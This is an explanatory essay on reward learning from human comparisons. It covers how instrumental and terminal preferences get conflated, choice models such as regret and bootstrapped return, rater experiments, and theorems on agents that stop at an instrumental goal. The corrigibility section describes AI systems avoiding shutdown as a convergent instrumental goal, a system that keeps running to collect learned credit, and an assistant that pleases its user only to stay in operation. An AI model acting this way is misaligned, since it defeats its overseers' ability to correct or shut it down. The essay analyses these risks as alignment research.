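# Separating instrumental from terminal preferences when learning reward models from human feedback

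## Instrumental and terminal preferences, and how reward models are fitted

Reward learning methods train AI systems on human judgements when nobody can write the objective down by hand. People compare pieces of an AI system's behaviour, a program fits a scoring function (the reward model) to their answers, and developers train the system to earn high scores. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is routinely used to build chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The people making the comparisons want some things for their own sake and others because of what they expect to follow from them. Both kinds of preference influence their answers, and the standard method combines them in a single score.

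Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the problem with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her preferences from her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may much prefer ice cream and eat vegetables she dislikes for her health, and the assistant can't tell which from this choice alone. If she enjoys vegetables, a helpful assistant cooks them more often. If she eats them for her health, cooking more of them is only somewhat helpful, and the assistant would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

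A terminal preference is wanting something for its own sake. An instrumental preference is wanting something because of what you expect it to lead to. (Much of the literature says "goal" or "value" instead of "preference".) Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a cleaner example than Alice's. Someone wants to save their sister's life, and also wants to give her penicillin. If they came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would want to avoid giving it to her, but they would still want to save her.

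Yudkowsky raises an objection to his own definition. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Nobody would save her then, so the wish to save her also seems to depend on consequences. He responds by replacing the English definition with a formal model in which outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities, which are a different type of quantity. If the model also tracks how one event leads to another, the sister's recovery keeps its own value, but the loss of the Earth outweighs it.

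A person can want the same thing both terminally and instrumentally. Alice may eat vegetables both because she likes the taste and for her health. If she learned that they do nothing for her health, her preference would weaken but not disappear. "Terminal" and "instrumental" therefore describe reasons for wanting a thing, and sorting the things themselves into two categories would misclassify many of them.

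### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has formal counterparts for both kinds of preference. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward $r(s,a)$ is what the state or action is worth in itself, so it corresponds to a terminal preference.

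Everything else comes from adding rewards up over time. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, uses the discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the return a policy can expect from that state onwards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. With a star for the best possible policy:

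$$Q_*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_*(s'), \qquad V_*(s) = \max_a Q_*(s,a)$$

The advantage, $A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, measures how far an action falls short of the best one available in the same state. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse action.

The value of a state is the total of what it is worth in itself and what it is worth as a means. The instrumental part of an action's worth is the second term in the formula for $Q_*$. In chess, the terminal part is almost absent. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns a reward of 1 to winning positions, −1 to losing ones and 0 to all others. Mid-game positions therefore have the same reward but very different values, and a player who protects the queen is responding to value.

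Some invented numbers for the Alice who eats for her health show how much reward and value can differ. Eating ice cream at dinner gives her a reward of 2, and eating vegetables gives her −1. The next day she feels either well, with a reward of 10, or poorly, with a reward of 0, and the example ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Dinner | Reward | Chance of feeling well | Action value | Advantage |
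|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 2 | 0.2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.8 | −2.4 |
| Vegetables | −1 | 0.8 | −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.2 | 0 |

Ice cream's reward is 3 higher than that of vegetables, but Alice chooses vegetables because their action value is 2.4 higher. If she came to believe that vegetables make no difference to how she feels, so that her chance of a good day is 0.2 whichever she eats, the action value of vegetables would drop to 0.8 and she would switch to ice cream, with all her rewards unchanged.

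Values do not add up the way rewards do. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that a sum of instrumental values may count the same good twice. The vegetable dinner's value of 6.2 is 7.2 for the next day's anticipated wellbeing, minus 1 for the taste. Adding the dinner's value to the next day's value would therefore count that wellbeing twice.

Some analyses drop discounting and let the process run for ever. Total reward can then grow without limit, so they compare policies by average reward per step:

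$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_1,a_1) + r(s_2,a_2) + \dots + r(s_n,a_n)\big]}{n}$$

If Alice's two steps repeated endlessly, eating vegetables every night would earn her an average of (−1 + 8)/2 = 3.5 per step, and eating ice cream would earn her (2 + 2)/2 = 2. Marklund and colleagues, who work in this setting, define the relative value of a state as the expected sum of later rewards, each minus the best achievable average.

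### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward learning infers rewards from choices, the reverse of the Alice example, where the choice followed from the rewards. The procedure in general use goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. The method has changed little since.

Fitting a reward model begins with collecting comparisons. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and showed them pairs of video clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair was left out. They typically answered in three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

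Next comes an assumption about where the answers come from. A choice model is a formula that links what a person values to the probability that they pick one option over another. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each option a score and passes the difference through a logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues took the score of a clip to be its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. For clips $h$ and $h'$:

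$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\left(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_t r(s'_t,a'_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.4 gives 92%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in Elo points to predict how often the stronger player wins. Because people sometimes err at random, even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers by coin toss.

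This step gives each option one number, which assumes that people's preferences are complete, consistent and stable. But according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and are sometimes cyclic. The choice of partial return matters more for separating means from ends, because it assumes that a person who judges a clip ignores everything that might happen after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares partial return with two other scores. Cumulative advantage is the sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value that the person assigns to the state where the clip stops, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$.

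With a choice model in place, fitting is ordinary supervised learning. A neural network $\hat r$ proposes rewards, the choice model turns them into predicted probabilities, and training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the dataset $D$, in which $h$ stands for the clip that the person chose:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(h,h')\in D} \log P_{\hat r}(h \succ h')$$

Predicting a 92% chance that the person would pick the clip they chose adds about 0.09 to the loss, while predicting 8% adds about 2.5. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the loss, and training adjusts the network's rewards to avoid them.

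Suppose now that Alice picks dinners according to the logistic formula, with action values as her scores, and takes vegetables 92% of the time. An assistant that fits partial returns to clips of her dinners, each ending when the meal does, will conclude that vegetables give her 2.4 more reward than ice cream. In fact, ice cream gives her 3 more reward than vegetables. A second Alice, who cares nothing for her health and gets a reward of 3 from vegetables and 0.6 from ice cream, would also choose vegetables 92% of the time. The assistant would fit the same 2.4, which is correct for her. It could not distinguish the two women by observing more dinners, because the fitted reward predicts both women's choice probabilities exactly.

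A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it under the assumed choice model. Here, the difference of 2.4 is identifiable, but its components are not. Marklund and colleagues use "conflation" for learning a reward that mixes true reward with value, so that the system rewards means as if they were ends. Like most researchers who have written on the problem, they want to keep value out of the reward. A newer, less tested proposal is to learn the instrumental part deliberately and keep it labelled as instrumental.

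The data also don't determine the reward's zero point, but this gap is less harmful. Adding the same constant to every reward raises the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the fitted rewards to have a mean of zero.

The last step trains a policy to collect as much fitted reward as possible, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the 2017 system, all the steps ran at the same time. The improving policy produced new clips, people compared some of them, and the reward model kept updating. The agent received human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. The fitted reward was used in place of human judgement for the rest, so an error in it can greatly change the final behaviour.

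### Chatbots, games and episodes

Chatbot developers follow nearly the same steps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, reward modelling, and reinforcement learning. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two replies and mark one as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). The reward model then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

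which is the same loss with whole replies in place of clips. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard recipe. The labels may come from a prompted language model as well as from people, and the recipe uses only the score at the last token of the reply, discarding the outputs at all earlier tokens.

The reinforcement learning stage subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that training started from, so the quantity to maximise is

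$$r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, rearranges the same mathematics to train the policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and with it the question of what the comparisons express.

Chatbots and game-playing agents differ more in what counts as an episode, the stretch of interaction over which the agent collects reward before starting afresh. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a game-playing agent's episode runs until a terminal time step. It can contain thousands of actions, so a two-second clip covers only a small part of it. For chatbots, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*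 (2025) gives the usual simplification, a decision process of length one in which the prompt is the state, the entire reply is the action, and the episode ends after that reply.

This removes the problem only within the formalism, where a one-step episode has no later states to anticipate. The person comparing replies still thinks about what happens later, such as whether the code will run next week or whether the student will understand the next exercise too. These expectations all affect the reply's score, because the formalism has no other place for them. Van Roy's 2024 notes treat a conversation as a sequence of messages, which restores the later states. A clarifying question may then have little or no reward of its own but a high value, because it leads to a better answer two turns later.

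### Corrigibility, and whose preferences are instrumental

An AI system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept and assist correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Besides not resisting correction, such a system would, for example, point out a fault in itself that its developers had missed. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because staying operational is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for a wide range of terminal goals. A system that pursues almost any objective will achieve less of it once switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if no one ever rewarded it for surviving. A corrigible system must either lack this motive or have a disposition strong enough to override it.

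Instrumental reasoning causes this problem, and instrumental preferences might help solve it, so two questions are easy to confuse. One is whether an AI has learned people's instrumental preferences, for instance that Alice wants vegetables for her health. The other is whether the AI holds its own goals instrumentally, pursuing them only as a means to something else. We can't determine this from what the AI has learned about Alice.

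An assistant could understand Alice's reasons perfectly and serve her healthy ice cream only because satisfied customers keep it in operation. It has learned which of her preferences are instrumental, but its own wish to please her is also instrumental, which should worry her. A second assistant, trained on the conflated reward, has no record that Alice wanted vegetables for a further reason. If training gives it the goal that the reward describes, it will want vegetables on her plate as an end in itself. A third assistant might keep "vegetables for Alice" as a provisional aim, tied to her health, and drop it when she learns that they do not help.

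An AI system might stay on as a means to some other goal, which is the familiar worry about shutdown, but Marklund and colleagues also describe one that treats staying on as an end. In their example, people want the system to shut down and value the steps towards shutdown only as a means. The learned reward mistakenly gives credit for each step in itself, so the system keeps running to go on collecting the credit.

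## What people are judging when they compare two behaviours

The experiments so far suggest that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it and also by the situation it ends in, and probably by how good the decisions in it were. The standard fitting method assumes that they judge only the rewards. If that were true, their answers would express only terminal preferences, and the reward model would have no instrumental preferences to learn.

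### Three ways to score a clip

The three scores for a clip correspond to three ways of judging it. Someone who judges by partial return counts the reward received during the clip. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return also adds their own estimate of the value of the state the clip ends in. Someone who judges by cumulative (summed) advantage assesses how good the decisions in the clip were.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare clips of behaviour by their regret, which is the summed advantage with the sign flipped. A clip made up entirely of best actions has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it.

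Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose the agent starts five steps away and rewards are not discounted. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away, so it doesn't reach the goal in either.

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
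| Value of the final state | −3 | −7 |
| Bootstrapped return | −5 | −9 |
| Summed advantage | 0 | −4 |

Partial return predicts that people will split 50–50 on this pair. The other two models both give the first clip a lead of 4, so about 98% of answers should favour it. The worse clip's regret of 4, which also appears in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), comes from two steps in the wrong direction. Each loses 2 points, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it.

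Partial return can also favour the wrong clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. The other shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so partial return favours the clip of the car that is about to crash.

Bootstrapped return and summed advantage agree on the grid pair for a simple reason. When nothing is left to chance, the advantage of an action is its reward plus the change in value it brings about. Over a whole clip, from its starting state $s_0$ to its final state $s_T$, the intermediate values cancel:

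$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V_*(s_T) - V_*(s_0)$$

If the person's value estimates are correct, the summed advantage is therefore the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. When two clips start in the same state, this subtracts the same amount from both, so the two models predict the same choice. If both clips also run to the end of the task, their final states have a value of zero, so partial return also predicts that choice. Which model we use matters most for short clips cut from long tasks, such as those Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors.

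### Positions, decisions and beliefs

The two models that include value can predict different preferences when the clips start in different places. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and one clip shows a step away from the goal from two steps out, while the other shows a step towards it from eight steps out. A person who judges positions prefers the first clip, because its bootstrapped return is −4 and the second's is −8. Someone who judges decisions prefers the second, whose summed advantage is 0 compared with −2 for the first.

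A good decision can also have a bad outcome, or a bad decision a good one, when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues analyse a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better action. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average and the safe action would be better.

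A person who judges outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whichever prize is offered, so no one could tell from their answers whether the gamble is worth taking. A person who judges decisions prefers the gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, even if the gamble was lost, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the gamble was won. Bootstrapped return does not help here, because nothing happens after the gamble, so the final values are all zero.

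Decisions therefore provide information that outcomes don't, but only if the person judging them knows which decisions are good. Marklund and Van Roy object to regret for this reason. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, but the person judging it wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure. This person prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. If a program has the real map and models the person as knowing it too, it can fit this choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

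Under bootstrapped return, another explanation is that the person assigns a high value to the left edge but has no terminal preference for being there. The false belief then affects $V$ but not $r$. This seems clearly better as a description of the person, although fitting both $V$ and $r$ from choices is a separate problem with its own conditions. Regret works best when raters are competent at the task, but developers often want AI help with tasks at which raters aren't competent.

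### Experiments with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret on a 10-by-10 grid in which a van makes a delivery. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each step subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The experimenters taught people these rewards as sums of money and had them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

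The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and kept 50. They dropped 58 for poor scores on a comprehension survey and 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep. On the remaining 1,812 answers, partial return had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.62, which corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 54%. Regret had a loss of 0.57 (about 56%), and tossing a coin would give 0.69 (50%). Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

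I find a simpler comparison in the same data more convincing than the losses.

 

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both subsets large enough to test. If people had judged by partial return alone, there would have been no correlation.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a flexible model that gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. It reached a loss of 0.55. The table compares its weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, with those implied by each choice model.

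| | Starting value | Partial return | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the final position almost as much weight as the rewards inside the clip. This large effect is the best available measurement of how strongly instrumental preferences affect such comparisons. The weight on the starting position was about halfway between what bootstrapped return and regret predict, so the data favour neither.

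The fitted weights are averages over everyone. A starting weight of −0.53 could mean that each person half-corrects for where the van began, or that half the people grade decisions and the other half grade positions. These possibilities need different remedies, because a single choice model could fit everyone in the first case but not in the second. Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including their own.

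They also tried adding a constant chance that a person answers at random, which Christiano and colleagues had set at 10%, but this didn't improve the fit of any model.

The choice of model also affected the learned rewards. With roughly 18 to 90 answers to learn from, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both always did. However, partial return had produced driving worse than random on the first round of data, and it reached near-optimal driving only after the researchers collected a second round specifically to improve its results.

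The problem arose because the reward's zero point was undetermined, which is harmless only when all episodes are the same length. Adding 2 to the reward at every step turns −1 into +1, so a van that should hurry to its destination would earn more reward by driving around forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this error, so the second round included pairs in which one clip ended early.

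### Later tests

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mainly studied whether training people and asking them different questions can change how they compare clips. The control groups, which received no such steering, provide further tests of the original finding. The table gives the share of answers each model predicted correctly by always picking the clip with the better score.

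| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van, "Which shows better behavior?" | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Van, control for the training experiment | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Spaceship, a new map with new rewards | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Van, control for the question experiment | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |

Regret did better in all four groups, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Some of the van results may not be new evidence, because the sample may overlap with the 50 people from 2022. The first group had 42 people from Mechanical Turk and a second round of collection involved 8, which also makes 50. The spaceship group is the most useful addition because it shows the same pattern with different rewards.

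In the training and question experiments, both clips in a pair began in the same state. With correct value estimates, regret and bootstrapped return make identical predictions for such pairs, so the 68.8% and 69.9% results support both models equally. The results are evidence against partial return, but they don't show whether people judge positions or decisions.

Other groups each learned to apply one of the models as a rule, then rated how often they agreed with it, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.2 for people who learned to pick the path with the higher score so far, and 6.3 for those who learned to pick the path with the highest possible final score. With the spaceship, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. Each group had only ten people, but their ratings are consistent with the choices of untrained people, and both suggest that people see looking ahead as the right way to compare paths.

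Filtering may have exaggerated the effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded 33 of 60 participants in the question experiment and 19 of 49 in the training experiment. Their comprehension survey, like the one from 2022, included a question about whether hitting a roadblock or entering the brick area is ever a good choice, and participants got credit for answering that it sometimes is. People who don't readily think of a bad step as a means to something better were more likely to fail. The filter was a reasonable way to remove inattentive participants, but it may also have selected for the kind of reasoning the experiments were meant to detect.

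The tasks were easy to understand, even where the best route was hard to find. Participants knew the rewards and how the van moved, so these experiments can't show what happens when people hold seriously false beliefs. No group in the table saw outcomes that depended on luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran one experiment, with ten people per group, in which tunnels sent the van to a random exit, but it was designed to steer people's answers. It remains unknown whether people naturally judge a behaviour by its luck or by its decisions.

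Evidence from larger tasks is less direct. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues fitted in 2017 reflected anticipated reward, as one would expect if the contractors comparing clips were considering what would happen after each clip ended.

### What a chatbot rating measures

The difference between the three models disappears when a chatbot's reply is treated as a single step, as it usually is. The episode ends with the reply, so the final state has a value of zero. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the starting value cancels. All three models then predict the rater's choice from the same quantity, $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, so more comparisons of this kind would not help to tell them apart. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise note that single-step training effectively removes the differences between choice models.

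The benefit of a reply still mostly comes after the rating, so the rater's score has to include a forecast. With $u$ for what the reply is worth in itself, $z$ for the possible later outcomes, $p$ for the rater's beliefs about them and $W$ for what each is worth, the score is roughly

$$\text{score}(x,y) = u(x,y) + \sum_z p(z \mid x,y)\,W(z)$$

This is a bootstrapped return for a clip one action long. The sum is the instrumental part.

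A rater's choice between two replies can depend heavily on their beliefs. In an invented example, a rater values a working program at 10 and pleasant writing at 1. Reply A is pleasant to read and looks reliable, while Reply B is plain and looks less reliable.

| | Worth in itself | Rater's estimate that it works | Rater's score | Actual chance that it works | Score with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
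| Reply A | 1 | 80% | 9 | 40% | 5 |
| Reply B | 0 | 60% | 6 | 90% | 9 |

The rater's scores differ by 3, so the rater chooses reply A about 95% of the time. With the same goals but correct beliefs, the rater would choose reply B about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to the first set of choices would learn that reply A is better by 3, but not that most of this difference came from the rater's forecast, or that the forecast was wrong. Letting the rater run both programs first would change their choice, and methods that show raters outcomes rely on this.

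Disagreement between raters is ambiguous for the same reason. Two people may want the same thing from a piece of code and still choose different replies because only one of them knows that a library is out of date. They could equally disagree because they have different goals, and the comparisons alone don't show which explanation is right. Standard fitting treats the disagreement as noise around a shared score.

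Nobody knows how much of a typical chatbot rating is a forecast. In the van experiments, the experimenters could separate the effect of the final position from that of the rewards inside a clip because they had set those rewards themselves. Nobody has a comparable list of what a reply is worth in itself, and neither Knox and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested text, so we can't assume that the weight of 0.94 on the final position applies to chatbots. The three models make different predictions again when people compare unfinished stretches of a longer conversation, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be particularly useful there.

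Raters may also consider how their ratings will affect the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues, published in 2024 and 2025, in which people often answered differently when they believed their answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. A rater who does this might mark down a reply they found useful because they don't want the system to give such replies to others. None of the three choice models has a term for using ratings as a means of shaping the system.

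## What goes wrong when means are learned as ends

People comparing clips give weight to where each clip ends, so a method that ignores this will record some of the value of that end position as reward. Marklund and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, use a small mathematical example to show that this error can make an agent fail completely, rather than just encourage it along much the same route. The agent reaches a useful position and stays there forever, without going on to what made it useful.

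### An agent that stops halfway

The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where nothing happens. From there it can reach an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step, and then a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. After the terminal goal it always returns to the common state. In each state the agent chooses between moving and staying.

| State | Reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
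|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\varepsilon$, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

Suppose that $M$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/15. (The figures from here on are calculations from the paper's formulas.) An agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. A lap therefore takes 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. No policy does better. The general formula is

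$$\bar r_* = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. One that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment. "Severe" refers to the worst outcome the environment allows, not to the absolute size of the loss.

The relative values differ greatly from the rewards. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 18.9, which is its reward of 20 minus the average reward per step of 1.1. The instrumental goal has a value of 16.8, although its reward is −1, because an agent there has already done the waiting and is one step from 20 points.

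### How much conflation it takes

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a mixture. A fitted reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$, where $0 < \beta \le 1$, if for some positive number $c$ and some constant $k$

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

$c$ and $k$ rescale and shift the fitted reward, which doesn't change which policy has the best average. At $\beta = 1$ the fitted reward is pure value, and at $\beta = 0$ it would be the true reward. The definition assumes that value isn't just a rescaled copy of reward, because if it were, there would be nothing to confuse.

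The table applies the definition to the worked example. Training favours whichever policy has the higher fitted average, and the last column gives what that policy actually earns.

| $\beta$ | Fitted reward, instrumental goal | Fitted reward, terminal goal | Fitted average if always moving | Fitted average if staying at the instrumental goal | True average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
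| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

In this example, conflation does no damage until $\beta$ reaches about 0.13, when the agent switches directly from the best policy to the worst.

A developer who inspected the fitted reward could easily miss the problem. At $\beta = 0.13$, its correlation with the true reward across the three states is 0.995. The terminal goal still has by far the highest reward, and the only noticeable error is that the instrumental goal has a reward of 1.3 instead of −1. This error is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal, because it can collect 1.3 there at every step but can collect the terminal reward only once every 17 steps.

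A larger prize and a longer wait make the example more fragile. With $M = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent stays at the instrumental goal once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.002. When $\varepsilon$ is small and $M$ is large, the threshold is roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$, so it approaches zero only if the prize is both large and rare.

This is the paper's first theorem. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the fitted reward earns −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. The proof shows that $\varepsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$ are sufficient, but these bounds are very cautious. For $\beta = 0.13$ they require an $M$ above 532, while the agent in the table already fails with an $M$ of 20.

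I would call a small $\beta$ a slight error, even though it multiplies values that can be much larger than the rewards. In the version with $M = 1000$, the instrumental goal has a value of 997, so even a tiny share of it matters. But at the threshold, this share only raises the fitted reward of the instrumental goal from −1 to about 1, in a problem where the terminal goal is worth 1,000.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

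So far $\beta$ has been an assumption. The paper's second theorem gives conditions under which the standard fitting method produces complete conflation ($\beta = 1$).

Suppose that a person compares two single transitions from the same state $s_0$. In one the agent arrives at $s_1$, and in the other at $s_1'$. If the person judges by bootstrapped return, the lead of one clip over the other is

$$\big[r(s_0) + V(s_1)\big] - \big[r(s_0) + V(s_1')\big] = V(s_1) - V(s_1')$$

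The fitting method assumes that the person added up the rewards of the states in each clip. It therefore explains the same choice with

$$\big[\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)\big] - \big[\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')\big] = \hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$$

The shared starting state cancels in both lines. With unlimited data, the fitted model's choice probabilities match the real ones, which requires the two leads to be equal. Differences in fitted reward then equal differences in value. If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward equals $V$ plus a constant for every state. The true reward of $s_1$ contributes only as part of $V(s_1)$ and cannot be separated out using these comparisons.

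The theorem assumes that the person judges by bootstrapped return with logistic noise, that every comparison is between single transitions from a shared start, and that the reward model can give each state any reward. But Marklund and colleagues' proof does not require the person's values to be correct. If someone wrongly believes that a place leads to treasure, the method will fit a high reward for being in that place.

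Their third theorem puts the other two results together. If people compare single transitions in the three-state example and value the states correctly, the trained agent earns −1 per step whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the right-hand side is about 1.08. The trip to the terminal goal is worth making only if $M > 1$, so complete conflation ruins almost every version of the example that meets this condition.

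The people in this example give sensible answers, none of which favor stopping at the instrumental goal, but an agent trained on them stops there. Two kinds of comparison are enough to link the three states. When people see one agent go from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal and another stay where it is, about 89% of the time they prefer the agent that moves. When they see one agent reach the instrumental goal and another remain in the common state, they almost always prefer the one that reached the goal. The scores learned from these answers correctly put the terminal goal slightly above the instrumental goal, by 2.1. But training adds up the scores over time, so an agent earns far more by staying at the instrumental goal for 16.8 at every step than by occasionally earning 18.9 at the terminal goal and then waiting a long time at 0.

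Unlimited data is the least realistic assumption. Under the logistic formula, a lead of 16.8 means that the person prefers remaining in the common state about once in 19 million comparisons. No real dataset could measure such a rate, and a fitted reward model would probably make the gap much smaller, because developers usually penalise extreme rewards. But a much smaller gap can still cause the failure. The agent stays at the instrumental goal as long as the fitted gap between that state and the common state is more than $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the terminal and instrumental goals, so here any gap above 0.14 is enough.

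Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the method recovers a mixture of reward and value from them. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but none of their three theorems covers this case. Since the threshold can be so low, their claim is plausible when the terminal goal is both valuable and rare. Their own aim is to separate means from ends, and they similarly say that a future method that only partly succeeds at this may still leave enough value in the reward to cause trouble.

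### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the example that make it so sensitive:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own rewards are well below average.

When both conditions hold, an agent can earn more of the fitted reward by repeating the preparation than by finishing the job. If the agent could collect the terminal reward repeatedly without a long wait, it would have much less reason to stop before finishing. And if the means were pleasant or profitable in themselves, repeating the preparation would harm people less.

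These two properties are a hypothesis about where problems may occur. The first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real reward models, because anticipated reward may strongly influence a fitted reward without making it an exact mixture of $r$ and $V_*$. They don't yet have a definition for this looser kind of conflation.

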